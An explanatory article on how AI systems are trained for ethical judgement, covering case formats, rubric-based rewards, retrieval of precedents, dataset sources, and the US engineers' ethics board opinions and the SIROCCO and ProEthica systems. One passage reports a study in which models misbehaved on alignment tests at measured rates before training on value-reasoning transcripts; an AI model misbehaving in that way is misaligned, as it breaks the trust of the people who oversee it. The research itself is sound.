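# Training data for teaching AI systems ethical judgement: expert rulings, hypotheticals and collected cases

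## What a training case contains and how a model learns from it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. Their developers then train them further on examples of the behaviour they want, and some of those examples concern ethics. Each of these ethics examples describes a situation that calls for a moral judgement, and usually records someone's judgement of it. The situations come from sources such as professional ethics boards, internet forums, novels and other AI models.

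A *case* consists of a description of a situation, called the *scenario*, and any judgement and reasons that come with it. The judgement is the *verdict*, which machine-learning papers call a label, and the written reasons for it are the *rationale*.

### One case in five forms

Suppose that a collection contains this invented scenario:

> A nurse on a night shift notices that a colleague has given a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller. The patient seems well. The colleague, who already has one warning on her record, asks the nurse to keep quiet.

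A verdict answers the question: "Keeping quiet would be wrong." A rationale might add: "The patient may still come to harm, and the doctors cannot watch for it if they do not know about the error. The hospital also cannot fix the cause of an error that nobody reports. The colleague's job matters, but less than patients' safety."

The rationale matters because the same verdict can be consistent with many lessons. A model trained only on the verdict "wrong" could learn that nurses should protect patients, or that employees should always report each other. These lessons can lead to different verdicts when the facts change, for instance if the colleague's mistake was a misspelt name on a form.

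People often reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short items from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral test questions. For many items, the judges also chose their reasons from a fixed list. They agreed on verdicts 88.1% of the time, but on what made an excuse good or bad, with four options to choose from, only 63.2% of the time. When they could tick any of ten moral principles to explain why an action was wrong, their selections overlapped by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score overstates the gap, because two judges score only 0.5 if one ticks "harm" and the other ticks "harm" and "respect".

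A *rubric* is a weighted list of points that a good answer should make or avoid. It suits free-text answers, where a bare "right" or "wrong" is too coarse. The weights here follow the format in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which runs from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important) and calls for at least 20 criteria per dilemma. Three are enough to show the idea:

| Weight | Criterion |
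|---|---|
| +3 | Tells the nurse to alert a doctor now |
| +2 | Takes the colleague's position seriously, for instance by suggesting that she report the error herself |
| −3 | Advises the nurse to keep quiet |

Finally, the nurse's case can serve as a *precedent*, a past case that helps to decide a new one. Suppose a pharmacist finds that a trainee has packed tablets of the wrong strength. The customer has not collected them yet, and the trainee asks the pharmacist to swap the box and forget about it. As in the nurse's case, someone wants to hide a dosing error, but this time nobody has taken the wrong dose. Of the two reasons for speaking up in the hospital, the need to learn from errors still applies and the danger to the patient does not. This suggests logging the mistake without raising an alarm, a conclusion nobody could reach from the old verdict alone.

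### Four routes from a case to a model

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model receives the scenario as a prompt and the recorded answer as the target. The training program computes how probable the model finds each successive word of the target, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make those words more probable. For a collection of $N$ scenarios $s_n$ with judgements $j_n$, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, describe the quantity to maximise as something like

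$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(j_n \mid s_n).$$

This expression rewards the model for matching the record, whether or not the recorded judgement is right. The model practises producing whatever the target contains, whether that is only a verdict or also a rationale.

Training examples that include an AI's reasoning about its values seem to work better than those that show only good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists a temptation to misbehave. Misbehaviour on similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. With transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values, it fell to about 3%. The added reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because those transcripts came from a model with extra instructions about good conduct, which may have improved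 them in other ways too.

*Reinforcement learning* needs no model answer to copy, only a way to score answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out a version that uses rubrics:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in their experiments).
2. A second AI model, the judge, checks each answer against each line of the rubric, yes or no.
3. A program adds up the weights of the satisfied lines and divides by the total weight. The result is the reward.
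4. The training program adjusts the model so that answers with higher rewards than the rest of their group become more likely.

In symbols, with $w_j$ for the weight of line $j$ and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults as things to avoid, so the last line of the nurse's rubric would become "does not advise silence", with weight 3, and the total weight would be 8. An answer that says only "call the doctor and report it" scores 6/8. One that sympathises with the colleague and suggests letting the matter go scores 2/8. One that has the nurse alert the doctor and gives the colleague the chance to report herself scores 8/8. Rewarding only the verdict is equivalent to using a one-line rubric, which would give the curt first answer and the considerate third answer the same score.

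On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking schemes written by physicians, models trained on case-specific rubrics scored 32% to 36%, while models fine-tuned on expert answers scored 20.4%. Training on AI-written rubrics worked about as well as training on human-written ones (35.9% and 34.8%) when the AI could consult a reference answer, and worse (32.0%) when it could not. These gains may not carry over to ethics, where the reference answer may itself be disputed.

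Scores depend heavily on the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents "vacuous credit", where judges give high marks for content that the answer lacks. Such a judge might award the first +3 in the nurse example to an answer that praises patient safety at length but never mentions a doctor. Rubrics also reflect the outlook of whoever wrote them, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that people may mistake cultural or institutional bias for an objective standard once it is written into the criteria.

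*Retrieval* leaves the model unchanged. A program stores past cases, looks up the ones most like the new question and places them in the prompt. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares this to the way lawyers reason from precedent. The method is attractive because people can often agree on a particular case when they cannot agree on the principle behind it.

Both the decisions and the facts in such precedents can influence a model. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 65 borderline refund, warranty and claims requests, each beside three near-copies with recorded decisions. Changing only those decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by 39.1 percentage points. An instruction to ignore past decisions weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The researchers detected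 no such effect in the largest Claude and GPT models, but the facts of the past cases still influenced them. When no decisions were shown, these models approved a borderline request less often beside past requests that plainly deserved approval than beside plainly weak ones. In one example, a shower that ran cold after ten minutes looked like a minor inconvenience next to a rental with no hot water at all. The study covered business decisions under written rules, but if moral cases work similarly, a store full of fatal overdoses could make the nurse's dilemma look trivial.

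The remaining route is *training on ordinary documents*. The case appears in the kind of text used in a model's first training, such as a news report about the nurse, a textbook chapter on hospital errors or a short story. The model learns to predict that text, with no question or sample answer. To test whether the format matters, Kutasov and colleagues rewrote documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, as questions and answers, and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on documents recalled the content better, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers hypothesise that models acquire most of their knowledge from documents and learn from chats how to use it.

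A fairly small share of documents may be enough to improve a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), stories and reports of AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of the training data, and according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the resulting models behaved better, even after further training. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies with mixed results. In some, the effect survived later reinforcement learning, while in others it mostly disappeared.

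### Tests that turn into training data

A *test set* is a group of cases that developers hold out of training and use afterwards to see what the model has learned. A *held-out test* can still closely resemble the training cases. An *out-of-distribution* test is harder because it uses situations unlike those in training, to check whether the learning carries over. The difference matters in practice, since a model that Kutasov and colleagues trained on scenarios close to their test behaved better on that test but no better on separate audits.

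Many public collections of ethical cases began as tests, but a test question with its answer can also serve as a training example. Some collections include a training portion. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses 18,200 items on duties and 13,700 on welfare from the training part of ETHICS to find places inside a model where its moral reasoning can be steered. Researchers also reuse tests because suitable training data is scarce. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, found no suitable data for training moral decisions by reinforcement learning, so they took 680 scenarios from MoralChoice, a collection built to examine models' moral beliefs. They had Claude reason through each one as a utilitarian (who aims for the best outcome), a deontologist (who starts from duties) and a virtue ethicist (who asks what a good character would do). They argue that fine-tuning alone lets a model memorise the right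 answers without learning the principle. After reinforcement learning, their model's choices on unseen scenarios moved clearly towards the utilitarian or deontological framework it had trained on. Those scenarios came from the same collection, however, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the learning carries over.

Test cases can also end up in a model's training data by accident. Famous dilemmas such as the runaway trolley are all over the internet and, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes, probably in the training text as well, so a model may be repeating a good answer from memory. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) therefore used 2,939 forum posts from the first three months of 2025, to reduce the overlap with the models' training text. This protection weakens with each new generation of models, because they are trained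 on more recent text.

### What people judge and what is right

If 83 of 100 people say that the nurse should speak up, a collection can record this as descriptive or normative data. *Descriptive data* record what people judge to be right, in this case that 83% of the group favoured speaking up. *Normative data* are meant to record what is right by some standard, such as a moral theory or a nursing code. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, express the difference formally as two tasks. One is to predict the distribution of judgements $P(j \mid q, \pi)$ that a population $\pi$ would give to a question $q$. The other is to produce a judgement and a valid derivation of it from a theory $T$. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

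A majority verdict describes what most people think. Concluding that they are right requires a further premise, a point that *The Specification Trap* (2025) traces to the philosopher David Hume. More votes of the same kind do not supply that premise. The need for it is clearest when the majority is wrong. For example, *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a discriminatory policy does not become just by being popular.

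The premise could be that the judges are good at this. If the 100 people are experienced nurses, their agreement is at least evidence about what overdoses do and the harm silence can do. The premise could also be that the majority is entitled to decide. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) starts from the fact that people disagree about morality and no theory settles the matter, so whoever picks an AI's values risks exercising authority over others without justification. Democratic procedures might provide that justification, but they would make the choice legitimate without making the verdict true, and a few paid crowdworkers are not an electorate. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi, a 2021 model trained to issue moral judgements, relied on data in which the majority of three such workers counted as the "gold" answer. *JETHICS* (2025), which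 presents a Japanese collection, concedes that even if the agreement of a whole society did determine what is right, its three or four people per example could not show it.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that any moral test with correct answers assumes that moral facts exist, which philosophers dispute. This objection has less force against data meant only to show how a stated standard applies. A person can correctly judge whether silence breaks a particular nursing code, for example, without taking a view on moral facts.

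The makers of a collection can ask judges for their own beliefs, or give them written guidelines and ask them to apply one belief consistently. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive, and urges makers to state which they have chosen. Calling the data descriptive does not settle how a model will use them. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) described Delphi's approach as descriptive, but Talat and colleagues replied that a system which tells a user "it's wrong" is handing down a norm, wherever its data came from.

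### Where the existing collections come from

*Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the field. It examines 45 datasets for testing how models judge moral questions and sorts their material into four sources. Text from the *web* is cheap and plentiful, but most of it comes from the discussion site Reddit, which over-represents young North American men. *Laypeople*, meaning paid crowdworkers or survey respondents, can supply many judgements, and surveys often use a representative sample. Material from *scholars* gives more control over what a scenario tests, but many of their instruments were designed to study human psychology. *Synthetic* material, written by AI models, is fast to produce and easy to target, but it reproduces the biases of the model that wrote it.

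A single dataset usually mixes these, and its scenarios and verdicts often have different origins. Scruples, for example, takes its scenarios from Reddit. In one part, the verdicts are Reddit users' votes; in another, paid workers compare pairs of actions taken from the posts. "A Reddit dataset" can therefore mean one with verdicts from Reddit users or one with only its scenarios from Reddit. Many of the 45 also reuse material from one another, so they offer less independent evidence than 45 separate ones would.

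The datasets often come with little explanation of the moral theory behind them. Nine name an ethical theory without explaining it, even though Clausen and colleagues accepted a one-sentence explanation, and eight state no theory. In three cases they could not tell whether the data were normative or descriptive. In others, the source of the data does not match the stated aim. ETHICS, for example, is meant to embody normative principles, but crowdworkers wrote most of its examples. The survey covers English-language papers about evaluation datasets and does not consider how models performed, so it shows how people built these datasets but not how well models learn from them.

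### Six questions for any collection

- Who wrote the scenarios? A real incident report contains awkward details that an inventor would leave out. An invented scenario can isolate the one feature that matters.
- Who judged them? A nursing board, a philosopher and a forum crowd could all condemn the nurse's silence, and each verdict would support a different claim.
- Does the collection record reasons? Without them, a model or a person has little to go on when a new case differs from the old one.
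- What is missing? Gaps can concern professions, cultures, languages or whole types of problem. Of the studies that Clausen and colleagues reviewed, 60 cover English and 12 cover Chinese, the next most common language along with Hindi and Spanish at 6 each.
- How much do the judges agree, with each other and with themselves on a second asking? Low agreement may mean careless work or a hard question, and only the reasons can help to tell which.
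- Who may use it? Anyone can read a public forum post or a published ruling, but that does not by itself give permission to train on it. *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios with rubrics, draws on sources under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse on stated conditions.

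## Opinions of the US engineers' ethics board and the systems built on them

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an association of licensed engineers in the United States, set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954. The board considers a description of a situation, decides what NSPE's Code of Ethics requires of the engineer in it, and publishes its reasoning. NSPE counts more than 650 of these opinions, and anyone can search them online.

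Each opinion has most of the parts a training case could have: a scenario, a verdict, a rationale, references to written rules and often precedents. The verdicts are normative data based on the board's interpretation of the Code.

Researchers have been building software on the archive since the 1990s. The two main systems, SIROCCO and ProEthica, find and analyse past cases for a human reader. Neither fine-tunes a model, so they give some evidence on whether a machine can find the right precedent but none on whether training on the opinions would improve a model's judgement.

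### From an engineer's question to a published opinion

After NSPE issued its Canons of Ethics in 1946, many engineers asked how such general statements applied to particular circumstances. NSPE traces its ethics board to those requests. According to NSPE's *New Ethics Case Studies Published* (2021), the board's first published opinion, in 1958, dealt with questionable actions on a hydroelectric project financed by the World Bank.

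The board interprets the Code but does not investigate or punish particular engineers. NSPE's president appoints its seven members, all of them licensed engineers. *Trusty Guide Helps Students Find Their Way on the Ethical Path* (Ingraham and Siegel, 2019) describes how the board produced one year's opinions. Some scenarios were real ones that NSPE members had submitted, and others were hypothetical. Each board member prepared to lead the discussion of two cases at a meeting in December. For each case, the leader read the facts aloud, and the board discussed what the people involved had done, what their obligations were and which parts of the Code applied. The board reached consensus on some cases in 25 minutes, but a few took over 90. Twelve opinions appeared the following March.

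The published facts are short and anonymous. People are called "Engineer A" or "City Administrator C", and any real place becomes "a medium sized city". This protects whoever submitted the case, but readers often can't tell whether a case is real or invented. The facts can also be one-sided. In Case 82-5 (the first number is the year), the engineer himself asked for the ruling, and the facts include his objections but not his managers' reasons for rejecting them.

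An opinion gives the facts, then one or more questions, a discussion, a list of the relevant Code sections and a conclusion, which is often a single sentence. Someone turning an opinion into a training example would use the facts and question as the scenario, the discussion as the rationale and the conclusion as the verdict.

The board works towards consensus, so its verdicts provide little evidence of how much engineers agree. Daryl Armentrout won NSPE's 2015 ethics contest with an essay on a conflict of interest, and Ingraham and Siegel report that several other members rebutted his opinion. The board has also revisited its own work. NSPE's ethics reference guide (2021) lists Case 99-13, on reporting a breach of a copyright licence, as a reconsideration of Case 97-12. But measuring agreement properly would require a second, independent board to judge the whole archive, and nobody has given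 the archive to one.

### Why one engineer had a choice and another had a duty

Two opinions on whistleblowing show how the board uses precedent. In Case 82-5, as NSPE published it, Engineer A works for a large company with defence contracts and reviews its subcontractors' plans. He tells his superiors that one subcontractor's submission would cause excessive cost and delay, and urges them to reject it. When they refuse, he keeps objecting, and they put a critical memorandum in his file, place him on three months' probation and warn that he may lose his job. He asks whether he has an ethical obligation or an ethical right to keep objecting.

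The board started from two older cases. In Case 61-10, engineers had objected to the redesign of a commercial product, but it posed no danger to health or safety, so the board had called it a business decision for management. In Case 65-12, engineers believed that a product was unsafe, and the board had found them justified in refusing to work on it. The defence dispute fitted neither case. Nobody alleged a danger to health or safety, but the board thought that dismissing the case on that ground would read the Code too narrowly, since the Code also covers public "welfare" and large sums of public money were involved. It decided that the engineer had no obligation to continue his campaign or to report his concerns to the authorities, but that he had a right to do so "as a matter of personal conscience", and that he might well lose his job for it.

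Case 88-6, NSPE's *Whistleblowing* opinion on a city engineer, starts similarly. Engineer A is responsible for a city's waste disposal plant and its settling ponds. Local food factories discharge large amounts of vegetable waste during the canning season, which overlaps with the rainy season, and she warns the city administrator that the system will not have enough capacity. He answers that they will face the problem when it comes. She also speaks privately to members of the city council. The administrator orders her to discuss the matter only with him, and when she disobeys, he puts her on probation and puts a technician who isn't a licensed engineer in charge of the system. She continues to advise the technician in secret. That winter, heavy storms fill the ponds, and waste will reach the river whether the city releases it or lets the ponds overflow. State law requires a report to the state's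 water pollution authority.

This time the board found that the engineer had not done enough. It quoted its statement from Case 82-5, the defence dispute, that the Code requires engineers to withdraw and report to the proper authorities only when the public is in danger. That condition had limited the engineer's duty in the earlier case, but the city engineer did have a duty to withdraw and report because the board considered contamination of the water supply a danger to the public.

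| Case | What was at stake | The board's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 61-10 | The quality of a commercial product, with no safety issue | A business decision for management |
| 65-12 | Equipment that engineers believed to be unsafe | The engineers may refuse to work on it |
| 82-5 | Unsatisfactory plans and wasted public money | A right to protest, but no duty |
| 88-6 | Contamination of the water supply | A duty to report to the proper authorities, probably the state |

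Suppose a model is given only the facts and verdicts of Cases 82-5 and 88-6. In both, an engineer warns a superior, meets a refusal, persists and ends up on probation, but only the second engineer has a duty to report. The model has to infer why. The first engineer is a man who works for a company and writes memoranda, while the second is a woman who works for a city and has private conversations. The rule "engineers in public employment must report" fits both verdicts, but the rule "women must report" fits them equally well.

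By the board's reasoning, an engineer at a private firm whose managers ignore her warning about a cracked dam has a duty to report it, but a city engineer who thinks the new town hall is overpriced probably doesn't. A model that had learned the rule about public employment would get both of these new cases wrong. The board said the duty was "particularly clear" for a public servant, so employment is relevant, but it didn't create the duty. Adding the Code references would not help much, since both opinions cite the same two sections on whistleblowing: II.1.a, on engineers whose judgement is overruled, and III.2.b, on plans that fall short of engineering standards.

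The rationale also contains guidance that can't be inferred from the verdict. The board found it difficult to say exactly when the city engineer should have gone to the state, but suggested the point at which she was reasonably certain that neither the administrator nor the council would act and, in her professional judgement, there was a probable danger to the public. The same conditions apply to cases that don't involve sewage, such as those about bridges or boilers.

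Still, a model trained on the rationales would pick up some odd habits along with the good ones. In Case 88-6, the board accuses council members of an ongoing disregard for the law, although the stated facts include only that the engineer spoke to them, not how they responded. The board also describes the defence case as an internal dispute between employer and employee that did not directly involve public welfare, but in 1982 it had declined to dismiss that case because public spending bears on welfare. Simplifying a precedent this way is common in legal reasoning and probably harmless for a person who can look up the original, but a model that sees only the summary learns a slightly different case.

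### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO: principles defined by example

Both opinions rest on a principle that sounds easy to apply: engineers must hold public safety, health and welfare paramount. NSPE's study guide even ranks the obligations, with the public first, the employer or client second and everybody else third. It's tempting to give a computer these rules and have it deduce the verdicts. Section II.1.a could look like this:

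$$\text{Overruled}(x) \land \text{Endangers}(x) \rightarrow \text{Notify}(x).$$

In words, if someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a situation that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The logic is simple, but it is hard to decide whether a particular pond in a particular winter "endangers" anyone or anything, and which authority is "appropriate". The Code defines neither term. Engineers also have to consider its sections together. In a later opinion on confidential information, NSPE notes that the confidentiality section contains no direct exception, but that the board has said many times that no section "should be read in a vacuum".

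Bruce McLaren, who built Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, saw this as the central difficulty of the field. McLaren's later paper *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* argues that first-order logic and the other tools logicians favour don't suit ethics, because ethical principles are too abstract for formal deduction. It adds that philosophers have proposed many theories but never agreed on which is best.

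The alternative in McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, is to take the definitions from the experts' decisions. An *intensional* definition gives the conditions that something must meet to fall under a term. An *extensional* definition lists the things that fall under it. Nobody has managed to write a usable intensional definition of "danger to the public". But whenever the board explains a decision, it links the principle to specific facts, and each link adds an entry to an extensional definition. McLaren calls this *operationalizing* the principle. The two whistleblowing opinions contain several such links:

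| Phrase in the Code | Facts that the board accepted as an example | Facts that it did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to public safety or health | Waste contaminating the water supply | Excessive cost and delay on defence work |
| "Proper authorities" | Probably the state water pollution authority | The city administrator and members of the council |
| "Withdraw from further service" | None in these two cases | Taking no responsibility for the plant |

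The examples the board rejected are at least as useful as the ones it accepted. For instance, a city council does not count as a proper authority when the city itself is causing the problem, which no one could learn from a dictionary.

McLaren's first system of this kind, Truth-Teller, which Kevin Ashley and McLaren described in 1995, dealt with a narrower problem. It compared two cases about whether to tell someone the truth and pointed out the ethically relevant similarities and differences, but left the verdict to the user. SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes) applied case comparison to a large set of engineering ethics cases. A user gives it a new situation, and it suggests Code sections and past cases that may be relevant. It was meant for engineers and students who would then do the analysis themselves.

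The program could not read ordinary English well enough to compare opinions, so people first had to translate each case into a restricted language that could still describe many kinds of situation. A web tool helped them enter cases fairly consistently. For the city engineer, the translation might be roughly this: an engineer reports a hazard to a superior; the superior forbids further discussion; the engineer tells other officials; the superior removes her from her duties; the hazard occurs. The board's links would attach Code section II.1.a to the relevant events, and its citations would connect the case to Cases 82-5 and 65-12.

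For the engineer with the cracked dam, a program that compares words would look for other texts about dams and cracks. Case 88-6 mentions canning, vegetables and ponds, so the program might rank it far down the list, below a dispute over the fee for designing a dam. Once both cases are in the restricted language, the similarity is obvious, because in each one an engineer reports a hazard and a superior suppresses the report. The system can then suggest section II.1.a, because the board tied that section to those facts, and it can follow the citations to the older cases.

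McLaren used an *ablation* experiment to test whether the links help. In this kind of experiment, the researcher compares the complete program with a version that lacks one component and attributes the difference to that component. SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and past cases better than the version without the operationalization information. It also did better than a program that searched the full text of the opinions.

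The ablation is the more convincing of these results, since both versions used the same hand-made case descriptions. SIROCCO's advantage over text search is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from the person who read every case and wrote down the important facts, which text search didn't have. Writing these descriptions is also the laborious part, since someone has to translate each new opinion, and two people might translate it differently.

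### ProEthica: a language model does the reading

ProEthica, from Christopher Rauch and Rosina Weber at Drexel University, uses a language model for most of that translation. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) introduced it as a system under development, with the engineers' board as its demonstration case. It builds on McLaren's idea that examples define principles, and is intended for professional ethics committees, which have to search growing archives for relevant precedents largely by hand.

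The system relies on an *ontology*, a formal catalogue that defines each concept and how it relates to the others. Without one, a model might label the same idea "public safety" in one case and "community wellbeing" in the next, and the program would fail to match them. The ontology restricts the model to defined concepts and flags anything new for a person to approve.

Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*, break a case into nine kinds of component. Roles, such as engineer or client, give rise to abstract principles, and principles specify concrete obligations. States and resources describe the circumstances and the knowledge available. Events prompt people to act, while capabilities and constraints set the limits on what they can or may do. The paper demonstrates this on Case 24-2, an opinion about an engineer who uses AI in design work:

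| Component | Number found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| States | 16 | The engineer lacks competence in AI |
| Resources | 29 | Section II.1.a of the Code |
| Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| Obligations | 18 | Verify designs that AI generates |
| Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify work beyond one's competence |
| Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
| Events | 3 | The client requests an AI design |
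| Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

The model goes through the text three times. It looks for roles, states and resources first, then for principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities, and finally for actions and events along with their order and causes. Each pass builds on the one before. A user checks the results every time, and in the demonstration this person changed five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain. (The numbers in the table add up to 133, though Rauch and Weber give a total of 134.)

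The system then analyses what it has extracted. For Case 24-2 it identified two tensions between principles, including one between efficiency and competence, and two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and validating the design. It listed six actions the engineer took and five alternatives, among them hiring a specialist or declining the project. In the last phase it assembled a timeline, profiles of four participants, the decision points and a comparison with 23 similar precedents in an interactive display that traces each item to its source.

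One opinion alone produced 18 principles and 18 obligations. The outcome of Case 88-6 depended on a single fact, the danger to the water supply, but a list of everything present in the case would also include the city's status as employer and the canning season. The hard part of using a precedent is knowing which item on the list mattered. ProEthica's analysis of tensions and conflicts is an attempt to identify it, but the demonstration covers one case and a user corrected the output, so it can't show how often the analysis would find the decisive fact unaided.

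ProEthica's method of retrieval suits the problem. Software usually compares texts by turning each into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This gives a single score for each pair of cases, with no explanation. Rauch's 2025 version combined such scores with matches between concepts in the ontology. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) describes a newer version in which every extracted item has its own embedding. A user can, for example, search for past cases with the same principles but different actions, and see which items produced the score. Ideally, the two whistleblowing cases would match closely on actions but poorly on states, where the danger to the water supply would appear.

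Rauch checks a model's conclusions using FIRAC, a scheme from legal writing that stands for facts, issues, rules, analysis and conclusion. An answer must contain each part in that order, and the program also compares it with professional norms stored as constraints. This should catch an answer that jumps from the facts to a verdict without naming a rule, but it would not reliably catch one that includes every part and reasons badly in the analysis.

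The evidence is still thin, though it has improved. In 2025 Rauch reported that ProEthica could find relevant precedents and kept closer to professional standards than a language model alone, but gave no figures and called the results preliminary. In the 2027 chapter (already available in 2026), Rauch and Weber tested across 119 cases whether the system could recover the precedents the board had cited. Its structured methods did so at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and also did better than embeddings of whole sections of text.

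How good this is depends on the random rate. A program that picked 10 cases out of 118 at random would include any particular precedent about 8.5% of the time. Three times that is about 25%, and eight times is 68%. A tool that finds two-thirds of the precedents could be useful to a committee, but one that finds a quarter would leave the committee to do most of the searching by hand.

The board's own citations are also an imperfect answer key. Board members cite the cases they remember, and some cases become favourites. NSPE's *Duty of Government Engineer*, for instance, revisits both whistleblowing cases at length. A program that found a better precedent the board had overlooked would lose marks for it. And a published opinion is an easier input than a new question, because its discussion names the earlier cases and retells their facts. A committee with a new problem has no discussion yet,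 so any test meant to predict the tool's usefulness to a committee has to hide the discussion from the program.

Rauch's doctoral dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), adds a study in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of ProEthica's five views of a case to be helpful for analysis. This is encouraging, but a view can be helpful and still be wrong. A more direct test would be whether committees reach sounder or more consistent decisions with ProEthica than without it. In a 2025 paper, Rauch planned a comparison with expert-annotated cases, which would measure consistency among other things, and pilot studies of usability and trust.

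ProEthica keeps its cases in a database outside the language model, so someone can update them on the day the board publishes or withdraws an opinion. This is an advantage because the older parts of the archive have aged badly.

### What a model would and wouldn't learn from the archive

The archive deals mostly with the business side of engineering. In NSPE's 2021 guide, which lists cases up to 2020, about 110 opinions have titles that begin with "Conflict of Interest". Another 46 concern advertisements, including calendars and telephone directories, and a separate entry elsewhere in the list covers a firm's name on baseball uniforms. About 30 titles mention public safety, health or welfare, and around 25 concern expert witnesses. Only three titles contain the word "whistleblowing".

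The opinions' titles understate some themes. Several opinions on a "duty to report" are effectively about whistleblowing, and one of them, Case 09-9, on reporting an impaired colleague, resembles the case of the nurse who discovers another nurse's overdose. The guide's index of Code sections gives a fuller count because it includes even passing mentions. Just under 60 opinions refer to section II.1.a, the rule for engineers whose judgement is overruled in dangerous circumstances, and nearly 150 refer to section II.4, on acting as a faithful agent for an employer or client. The archive would give a model trained on it much more material about loyalty and disclosure than about what to do when loyalty becomes dangerous.

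An AI system trained on these opinions would also learn the ethics of one profession in one country. A few opinions deal with gifts to foreign officials or with engineers outside the United States, but the Code they apply is American, and NSPE warns in its own study guide that professional standards vary between states, organisations, countries and cultures. The opinions rarely concern families, friendships or medical treatment. The board has taken up newer subjects such as driverless vehicles, and according to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review* (2025), the latest opinions cover artificial intelligence and sustainability. But there were only four opinions that year, compared with twelve in 2019.

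Age is a more serious problem. NSPE states on the index page of its archive, *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, that opinions from before 1980 are there "solely for historic purposes" and may no longer be valid. Going by the case numbers, that applies to about 240 opinions, more than a third of the total. Some of them interpreted a former ban in NSPE's Code on competitive bidding, in which engineers offer clients competing prices. After a Supreme Court decision in 1978, a federal court order rescinded the ban and every opinion interpreting it, because they unlawfully interfered with engineers' right to give clients price information. The guide still lists eleven titles on competitive bidding, dated from 1960 to 1975.

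Fine-tuning a model on the complete archive, including the bidding opinions, would teach it that quoting a price can be unethical. Developers could easily avoid this by leaving out everything before 1980, or by including the date and telling the model what has changed. The bidding opinions are harder to reconcile with the view of the philosopher Michael Davis, who teaches engineering ethics with these cases and told Ingraham and Siegel that the cases offer proof that engineering ethics is "in some sense, objective". The cases do show that engineers share a standard and can reason from it, but the bidding opinions show that a profession's shared standard can mainly suit its own members.

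Splitting the archive into training and test cases also needs care, because the opinions repeat one another. NSPE's *Incomplete Plans and Specifications* retells Case 82-5, including the verdict and the reason for it. If the original is in the test set and the retelling is in the training set, the model will have been trained on the answer. Outside the archive, the Online Ethics Center's *Do Engineers Have a Right to Protest Shoddy Work and Cost Overruns?* (1999) turns the same case into an open-ended classroom exercise about an engineer called Kim. A fair test would keep each case and everything that cites or adapts it on the same side of the split.

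Developers may need permission to train on the opinions, and would be wise to ask NSPE first. NSPE reserves all rights in the Code. The Online Ethics Center's *City Engineer* (2006), a copy of Case 88-6, is also catalogued as all rights reserved, with no additional licence for public reuse. Looking up a few cases at a time, as ProEthica does, may raise fewer difficulties than copying hundreds into a training set, but it could still require permission.

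### The charge of "business professionalism"

*Engineering Ethics and Unionization* (Stepback and Valle, 2024) examines the board's opinions on trade unions and finds a consistent bias towards employers. It attributes the bias to "business professionalism", the belief that engineers are, and should be, beholden to the companies that own and profit from their work. The paper argues that the board uses the Code to justify opposing unions, although the Code's ethical principles do not require it to do so.

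In one of its older opinions, on union membership, NSPE acknowledges that national labour law entitles engineers to join a union, then restates its long-held view that professionalism and unionism are incompatible. It doesn't give the reasons, which it considers too familiar to need repeating. Whatever one thinks of unions, this opinion would be poor training material for a model because it states a position without the argument for it.

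NSPE does not seem to have answered the criticism directly, but its position had already shifted by then. In an opinion about unionised field technicians, NSPE reports that its directors removed language on collective bargaining from the Code in February 2001, on the ethics board's recommendation. The criticism therefore fits the early archive better than the current Code, although removing the language doesn't show that the outlook behind it disappeared.

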